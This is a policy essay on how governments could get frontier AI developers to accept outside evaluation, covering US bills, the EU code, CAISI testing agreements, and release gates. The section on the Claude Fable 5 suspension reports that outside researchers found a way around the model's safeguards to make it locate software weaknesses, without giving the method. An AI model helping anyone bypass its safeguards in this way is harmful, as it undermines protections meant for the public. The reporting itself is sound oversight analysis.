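Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released a plan for developer licences in October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate. A new federal authority would issue charters to smaller companies and manage government testing. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. The plan is a framework rather than an introduced bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

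A charter is a powerful incentive because a developer without one would have to close. For the same reason, a threat to withdraw it is hard to believe, as officials would hesitate to go that far over a dispute about documents, just as they would hesitate to shut a data centre. A ten-year charter is also long for an industry that releases new models every few months, so the authority would need smaller penalties for problems during the term, such as a developer keeping evaluators waiting in the third year.

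Jayapal attaches many other conditions to the charter. Companies would have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and they could own AI systems or AI infrastructure but not both. Whatever their merits, these rules make the charter more burdensome to accept without giving evaluators any more access.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a narrower bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

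| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Also register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
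| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Also retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A company that spent $20 billion on a model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and never need an auditor. This gap is odd because a developer with hardly any customers already has less reason to invite evaluators. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so closing the gap would take another act of Congress.

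A large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to develop or run a frontier model, which makes registration a little like a licence. But the statement covers only matters such as ownership and contact details, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a developer because its models seem dangerous.

### What auditors and verifiers would check

The annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. A developer could pass by keeping weak promises, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for those promises. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), would judge whether the framework and the developer's safety measures were good enough. The verifier would also cover models the developer used only internally.

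Both would be entitled to timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. The bill specifies no access level or minimum number of days, but verification would be continuous, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by waiting out a short testing period. The verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access and send its report to the developer and the government at the same time. Developers could redact the public version, but officials could ask for the full one.

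The standard that verifiers would apply is much weaker than the access rules. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Read literally, this standard would allow a model with a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of damage if its expected benefits exceeded $50 billion. Nobody can estimate either figure well, so a verifier could defend almost any conclusion. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a related complaint at a conference, arguing that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

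A developer that denied access could pay up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The smallest company in the top tier averages about $4.6 million in revenue a day, so the maximum fine would take roughly a fifth of its daily revenue. A few days of fines would matter little to larger companies, but a year of concealment could cost $365 million, well above the $111 million loss needed to deter it in the earlier worked example. Counting violations by the day is sensible because the total fine rises the longer a developer hides something.

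The fine only works if someone finds the breach, and employees are often best placed to do so. The bill creates a confidential channel for the public, including employees, to report incidents. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill dropped an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee who used the channel could lose their job. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects to the omission. Restoring these protections would be an easy way to make detection more likely.

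The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on new findings. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way, and a developer could sue if one tried. This clause would give developers legal protection, because they would know in advance how the government could stop them and what it would have to prove. They would have this protection whether or not they had cooperated with evaluators.

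### Why the licences go to verifiers

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that licensing verifiers avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Specialists would choose the tests, while the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. An applicant would submit its proposed methods and a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete.

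The threat of revocation is also more credible when the licence belongs to a verifier. A government that depends on a developer's models may be afraid to shut the developer down, but it can revoke a small verification firm's licence without disrupting the economy. This advantage would shrink if only one or two firms qualified, which is quite possible when there are only a few hundred specialists in the world. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report on the state of the market each year.

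Licensed verifiers would also receive legal protection. People harmed by a catastrophe could not sue a verifier over its assessment of the model unless wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Victims who had lost only property could not sue even over wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small non-profit might refuse to assess a product that could cause billions of dollars of harm. But the immunity would depend on whether the verifier held a licence when it made the assessment, so if the government later revoked the licence because the verifier had been careless, the verifier would still be immune for its old reports.

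### Lenient verifiers

Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so lenient verifiers might win more business. Keith says Utah lawmakers are considering the same problem as they decide whether to make AI audits mandatory. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promoted the verification model, takes no money from AI developers, but the verifiers would need paying clients.

The FRONTIER Act would partly guard against lenient verification. The Under Secretary's rules would have to cover conflicts of interest and require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified were found to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore want to report every serious weakness it found.

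How much a licence discourages lenient reports depends on how often anyone discovers them. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer and has a 50% chance of losing the contract if it writes a critical report. Being lenient saves it $2.5 million on average. If exposure would lose it a licence worth $50 million, but the chance of exposure is only 1%, leniency costs it $0.5 million on average. Catastrophes are rare, so the chance of exposure would stay low if bad verification came to light only after one.

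The Under Secretary could improve this by using the bill's power to order repeat assessments. If a second verifier repeated one assessment in ten and recognised leniency half the time, the chance of exposure would rise to about 6% and leniency would cost $3 million, just enough to deter it in this invented example. However, the second verifier might be lenient towards a competitor that would one day check its work, so the government would do better to choose and pay for the repeat itself.

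### A single national rule as a reward

The FRONTIER Act's main benefit to developers is that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on them concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set rules for the AI they buy. The Act gives developers no licence or immunity.

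The industry has wanted one national rule for years. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the value of the FRONTIER Act's narrower override.

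Every developer would benefit from a national rule, even a developer that hid documents from its verifier. The override might therefore persuade the industry to support the bill, but compliance would depend entirely on the fines. The Under Secretary also could not withdraw the override if the industry cooperated badly, because that would require Congress to change the law.

The timing also favours developers. The bill sets no delay for its override of state laws, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Verification would start later, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence. If officials took all the time allowed, the override would take effect about a year and a half before the first verifier had to start work. The AI Verification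 and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but in a statement published by Capitol Releases it asked Congress to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready.

Congress could also make the override temporary. The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That limit would have given developers a collective reason to cooperate, because lawmakers could consider their record before renewing the override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the conference that Keith covered. He thinks even that is too long to stop states from responding to new risks.

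### The November rewrite

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, when the bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the November elections, Democrats won control of both houses of the next Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would change the override into a minimum standard, so states could keep laws that protected the public more than the federal law did.

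Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

The floor would remove most of the reward, because a developer would still face the federal duties and any state could add stricter ones. Officials or courts would also have to decide which state rules were more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. For example, a state might require shorter audits with deeper access, and it isn't obvious whether that would be more protective than the federal rules.

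The change protects the public against a weak federal law, and the new majority may feel less need to offer the industry anything. But the change could lose the bill Republican votes. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before then. None of the three speakers Keith reported on predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

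### Protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour can offer each developer a benefit that depends on its own conduct. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed one for AI. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies approved by the state's attorney general. If someone then sued over an injury or property damage, the developer could defend itself by showing that its model was certified at the time. The bill changed before it became law in 2026, so the final version may not include this defence.

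The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers a narrower set of lawsuits. It would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI product and an error harms a client. In return, a developer would have to publish its model's specifications and known weaknesses. It would lose protection if it failed to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new type of failure. The bill would not protect developers who acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. Developers would not have to give external evaluators access to qualify for protection.

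An invented example shows both the appeal of such protection and its main danger. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that leads to $5 billion of claims, and courts would hold it liable in 60% of such accidents without protection and 20% with it. Protection cuts the developer's expected annual liability from $60 million to $20 million, a saving of $40 million. If cooperating with evaluators costs $20 million, the developer will volunteer.

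Now suppose the developer could halve the chance of an accident by spending $15 million on better safeguards. Without protection, the safeguards would save it $30 million a year in expected liability, so it would buy them. With protection, they would save it only $10 million a year, so it would not. The safe harbour would have secured an evaluation but made the developer less careful, which could easily leave the public worse off.

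A developer might also keep its certificate after weakening its safeguards or concealing a new danger. SB 813's original defence required certification at the time of the injury, which would help here only if certifiers cancelled certificates promptly. The RISE Act's 30-day rule is a better model because a developer that fails to act loses protection without an official having to intervene. A safe harbour for evaluation could similarly lapse when the developer substantially changed its model or ended an evaluator's access. It could also exclude developers that ignored a serious finding, so that they still had a reason to fix what evaluators found.

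Small developers may struggle to afford this protection. If certification costs $2 million, a company with revenue of $10 million may go without it while a larger rival gains an advantage in court. This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's audits, because a company needs one only after spending at least $1 billion on AI development. For the smallest company covered, paying $2 million every year would equal about 0.6% of its average annual AI spending. A safe harbour open to smaller companies could use tiers too, or a government could pay their certification fees.

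### Tax credits tied to compliance

A government could also reward developers through the tax system. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a tax credit for additional safety spending, but a developer could claim it without giving external evaluators access. Lawmakers could instead make an existing tax benefit depend on external evaluation. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a similar condition for data centres, whose owners would get certain tax benefits only if they met efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

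Tax benefits are easier to withdraw than a building or a shipment of chips, because developers claim them each year and the tax authority can demand the money back after an audit. But an ordinary credit is worth little to a developer with no taxable profit, and a fast-growing AI company may have none for years. A payment that did not depend on profits would reach such a company, but it would cost the government more.

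### What the European code offers

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models since August 2025, whether or not they sign the code of practice, but signing makes it easier to show that they comply. Signatories can rely on the code, while other developers must convince the European Commission that their own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

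Signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models as well as testing them internally. A developer can skip external evaluation only if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. The second exception is reasonable given how few evaluators there are, but a developer could offer such poor terms that nobody suitable applied. The Commission should check the terms offered as well as the length of the search.

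After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including those with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to take legal action against evaluators or cut off their access for testing a model and publishing the findings in good faith. This partly provides the safe harbour that researchers asked American companies for in 2024.

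The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through the developer's servers or to its source code. It can also order safety measures or restrict a model's sale. Its fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

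The Commission can fine a developer for denying it access to a model even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, so the penalty applies to a failure to cooperate, as the compliance condition requires. The reward for signing the code is fairly small by comparison, since the underlying duties apply to everyone who sells in the European market. It was still enough for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sign, but Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that external evaluation was not its main objection to the code.

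### Illinois and the case for a plain duty

Illinois offers developers no comparable benefit. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the state's SB 315 is the only one of the three main state laws on frontier AI to require third-party audits. When audits are mandatory, the state doesn't have to estimate what a developer would accept in return for one, or offer benefits for cooperation it could have had without them. Virginia has been more cautious and asked officials only to study whether licensed verifiers would work.

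SB 315 also gave the federal government something to offer developers, because a promise to override state audit rules would be worth little if no state required audits. Developers that must meet one state's audit requirement, and expect other states to add their own, have a reason to accept a federal requirement in exchange for uniform rules. Sanctions had similarly given the United States something to offer Libya, since it could promise to lift them.

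Rewards are often unnecessary when a government can require audits, provided the developer is within its reach, the fine is large enough and someone is likely to notice a breach. A duty that binds every major developer can also benefit the careful ones, because their rivals can no longer gain time by refusing evaluators. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some industry leaders have joined the calls for Congress to act, though it is unclear how much oversight they would accept.

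But a legal duty applies only to developers that operate or sell in the jurisdiction, and it can secure only the access that lawmakers can specify. A law can require a company to hand over its test results, but it can hardly require engineers to suggest where else an evaluator should look. A developer that expects to benefit from good relations with the evaluator may volunteer such help, whereas one that only wants to avoid a fine will probably do the minimum.

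Rewards may also be necessary to pass a federal audit requirement. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, who prefers that the industry regulate itself, could also veto the bill. Supporters of mandatory audits will therefore need some Republican votes, and uniform national rules are one of the few things they can offer in exchange.

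## Permission to deploy as the reward

Congress may take years to pass an audit requirement, but the executive branch already tests leading models before release. In June 2026 it also held back the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI while it examined them. A government gives up very little by granting permission to deploy, and almost every developer with customers wants it.

### The CAISI testing agreements

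CAISI's predecessor signed the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American developer now accepted reviews the industry had resisted for years, though its list omitted Meta.

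Under the agreements, developers let the government test models before release and assess them again afterwards. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The announcement doesn't specify how many days evaluators get or whether they see training records, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests are.

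It also doesn't offer developers an explicit reward. They can learn of faults in time to fix them, and they have one main point of contact in the government, but these benefits seem too small to explain why five rivals signed. An article on the website PixelMind AI calls the deals a hedge that lets developers get ahead of likely regulation. This is one writer's interpretation, and the companies haven't said it themselves, but it fits the government's executive order on AI testing a month later, which expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

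Freedom from regulation would be a weak incentive to sign an agreement. A developer that never signed would enjoy it too, and CAISI can't promise it, because Congress and the states make the laws. Anthropic's agreement also didn't protect the company when the government objected to one of its models in June.

### How a release gate works

A release gate is a rule under which a developer may deploy a model only after an evaluation. A complete one has six steps:

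1. **Notice.** The developer tells the government that a model is coming, and officials decide whether the rule covers it.
2. **Access.** The developer delivers the agreed versions and documents. The testing period starts when evaluators confirm that they have everything.
3. **Testing.** Evaluators work for a fixed number of days.
4. **Findings.** Evaluators send their findings to the developer and the officials at the same time, and the developer can reply.
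5. **Decision.** A named official approves the release, attaches conditions or refuses, using a standard that the government published in advance.
6. **Release or halt.** The developer offers the model to more users, or fixes the problem and returns to testing.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, includes only the first few steps. Developers can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", which depends on how well it performs on classified tests of hacking ability. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

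A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would add the missing decision. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its main terms:

| Step | Executive order of June 2026 | American AI Security Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models, and again after substantial changes |
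| Access | The model, with protection for the developer's secrets | The model, plus information on training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| Testing | Hacking ability, for up to 30 days | Hacking ability and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, for 30 days and possibly 30 more |
| Decision | None | The developer must generally follow the National Security Agency's recommendations |
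| If the government is late | The developer may release | The developer may release |

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points out that it builds much of the machinery for government review. Agencies finished the detailed framework by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but it was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A framework that outsiders can't read is a poor incentive, because a new developer can't plan to meet terms it has never seen.

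Every release gate also makes permission depend on both cooperating with the evaluation and getting a good result, which a provider would do better to keep separate. A government can partly separate them by pausing the testing period when a developer withholds a document and resuming it when the developer delivers the document. A developer that cooperates fully may release the model on the due date unless evaluators have found a danger above the published standard. Cooperating therefore earns the developer a prompt decision, even if it doesn't like the decision.

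### Claude Fable 5: suspension and return

Ten days after Trump signed his order, his administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

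At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either version. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

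In February the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after the company refused to let it use Anthropic models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The ban applied only to the Pentagon and its partners.

The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find weaknesses in software. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones could find the same weaknesses. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's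 full hacking abilities. The two accounts can't both be right. CAISI might have settled the question publicly, but it stopped publishing its research that summer.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new safety filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

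Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the evaluators.
- It will quickly report serious ways round its safeguards and let officials test the fixes.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.
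- It will work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for the industry.

These commitments don't specify a minimum number of days or an amount of compute, and they don't give evaluators a right to publish. Anthropic doesn't say whether the government demanded the commitments in return for lifting the controls.

### What the suspension achieved

Anthropic responded quickly to the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Once the directive arrived, the company took Fable offline immediately, and within 18 days it had a new filter and had made more promises. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which would be difficult if investors thought the government could switch off its models at any time.

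How much the government gained is less clear. Anthropic had nearly two years of experience with government testing and had spent weeks helping officials develop the approach in the June order, so it might have offered some of the same commitments anyway. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the suspension corrected a fairly small weakness.

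The suspension was also a poor incentive for cooperation. Anthropic had let government testers in before the launch and lost its permission anyway. Suppose general release earns a developer $20 million a day, and any developer has a 10% chance of a similar 19-day suspension. The expected loss is $38 million whether or not the developer allows testing, so the threat gives it no reason to accept evaluators. The threat may even give it a reason to keep them out, since the directive followed a report by outside researchers.

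Christopher Padilla, a former export control official quoted by CyberScoop, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". A government can reply that it sometimes has to act within hours and can't reveal what it knows. This justifies a short emergency suspension, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had no standard to meet to end one. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process with clear technical grounds.

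Anthropic is drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each way around a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Such a standard would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. But if developers apply the first criterion by comparing each model with those already on sale, every release will make the next one look less dangerous, even as the whole market becomes more capable.

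### Limited release as a staged reward

OpenAI had an easier time with GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first such request to an American developer before a release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reported that the Commerce Department allowed a wider release after more testing. The public launch followed on 9 July.

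Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. OpenAI probably felt some pressure to agree while Fable was still offline. But it could plan for the delay, no paying customer lost a product, and general release came only 13 days after the preview.

Both cases suggest a way to divide permission into stages, with a different evaluation before each one:

| Stage | Who can use the model | Evaluation needed first |
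|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Tests for dangerous capabilities and a check that nobody can easily steal the model |
| Small preview | About 20 vetted organisations | Outside tests of a version without safeguards, and a check on how the developer vets users |
| Wider preview | 100 or more vetted organisations | Outside attacks on the safeguards, and a review of any misuse during the small preview |
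| General release | Anyone | Tests of the exact version that will go on sale, including every fix |
| Major update | Anyone | Repeat tests of whatever the update could have changed |

Vetting users can replace some safeguards, which is why Mythos could return before Fable despite having fewer safeguards. Releasing a model to vetted users also lets the developer earn some money and learn from real customers while evaluators are still working.

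This schedule leaves most of the reward until the end, like the earlier example with a larger last payment. Suppose the model earns $1 million a day in the small preview, $3 million in the wider one and $20 million after general release. If the developer delivers a required document five days late during the wider preview, general release moves back five days and the developer loses $85 million. That loss is a strong reason to deliver on time, but it doesn't help with documents that evaluators don't know exist, so the provider still needs interviews and later checks.

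After general release, the government has nothing more to offer for that model, but it can still withdraw permission. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. A government should therefore finish every test before it allows a developer to publish the weights.

Staged release also gives whoever picks the early users a good deal of power. The June order lets officials help choose the trusted partners. A bank that gets a new security tool a month before its competitors has an advantage, and a company with friends in government may get on the list more easily. Published selection criteria would reduce this problem, but they would also make it slower to add a hospital or power company that urgently needed the tool.

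### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a much earlier check, which would make permission to keep developing a model, and not only to release it, depend on evaluation. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set a training compute threshold above which developers would have to accept audits of the model, their information security and their governance, meaning how they make and enforce decisions about safety. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

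A threshold based on compute is practical because compute is easier to measure than danger and a few companies supply most of the hardware. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so the threshold would need regular revision. Proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, compared with 10²⁶ in the FRONTIER Act. The lowest figure is 100,000 times smaller than the Act's and would cover so many harmless models that the world's few hundred evaluators could not audit them all.

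The institutes would also have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument by a researcher named Righetti that test results are better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. A model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably no help to someone building a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily much help either. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts. Scholefield and colleagues also review proposals by Miotti and Wasil, who would instead make developers provide positive evidence that a model is safe.

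The disagreement affects who bears the burden of proof at any release gate. Righetti's approach would have required the government to show that the weakness in Fable gave attackers something new, while Miotti and Wasil's would have required Anthropic to show that it didn't. A reasonable compromise would be to put the burden on the developer before general release and on the government afterwards, since withdrawing a model harms people who have come to rely on it. A danger discovered late would then be harder to act on, so the government would also need a temporary emergency power, such as the time-limited orders in the FRONTIER Act.

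### Models that stay inside the company

The June order's 30 days come before a planned release, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for six months, for research or to write its own software, without the 30-day period applying. Anthropic's new commitment on early access also refers to "broad release", which might leave out a model that only its staff or a few partners used. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can cause harm with a system it never releases.

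Developers already consent to some of this testing. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, and the order lets developers ask about models still under development. A government could make this testing dependable by placing the first gate before internal use, as in the table above, or during training, as the treaty would.

A rule that also covered internal versions would require many more evaluations and expose more secrets. A developer that trains ten internal versions for every one it releases would need eleven evaluations instead of one. A government could limit the rule to versions that many employees use or that can act without close supervision, but developers would then help decide which versions qualified. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions, although this would let outsiders see the company's most sensitive work.

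### Delay when rivals are close

A month's delay matters much more to a developer with a close rival. Suppose one developer plans to release a model on 1 March and its rival plans to follow on 15 March. If only the first goes through a 30-day review, it releases on 31 March, 16 days after the rival. If both go through the review, the first developer keeps its two-week lead. Anthropic calls for rules that, like the review in the second case, apply "equally across frontier model developers".

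Equal treatment has drawbacks too. The public waits longer for both models, and a foreign developer outside the rule may overtake the developers it covers. Developers could also agree to wait, but competition law may forbid this. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio has proposed an exemption for companies that coordinate delays or other limits to reduce AI security risks, if they give written notice first. This would let careful developers slow down together without waiting for a law that requires it. It could also help a few large companies hold back a product for commercial reasons while claiming to do so for safety, so someone would have to read the notices closely.

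A firm deadline limits the delay for everyone. Gottheimer's bill sets one and lets a developer deploy if the government misses it. But an understaffed evaluator would let models through by default, so a deadline is safe only if the government pays for enough people to meet it. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the budget of CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

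### A government that hesitates

Developers may doubt that a government would stop a leading company. On 21 May, Trump called off signing an earlier version of his order. In *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, binarybreakaway (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to hinder America's lead in AI. The version he signed in June had a shorter review and no power to refuse a release.

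Yet the same administration suspended Fable ten days later, so its hesitation evidently varied by company and over time. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Pentagon. Although there is no evidence that this caused the directive, other developers may conclude that good relations with the White House protect them better than good test results. AP reports that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften or suppress findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money and influence.

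A government could make its threat more believable by giving the decision to an independent agency with a published standard and requiring written reasons for every approval or refusal. Officials would then find it harder to spare a favourite or punish a critic. But an independent agency is harder for voters to control, and it may enforce a bad standard for years. Smaller penalties also make the threat more believable. Keeping a model in preview for another two weeks does much less damage than a recall, so a developer has more reason to believe officials would impose the delay.

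The most important choice is what happens by default when officials miss the deadline for a decision. If the developer may then release the model, a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can simply do nothing. If release still requires approval, a slow or hostile agency can keep a safe product off the market indefinitely. A missed deadline could instead allow a preview for vetted users but not general release. The developer would earn something while it waited, and officials would still have to decide on general release.
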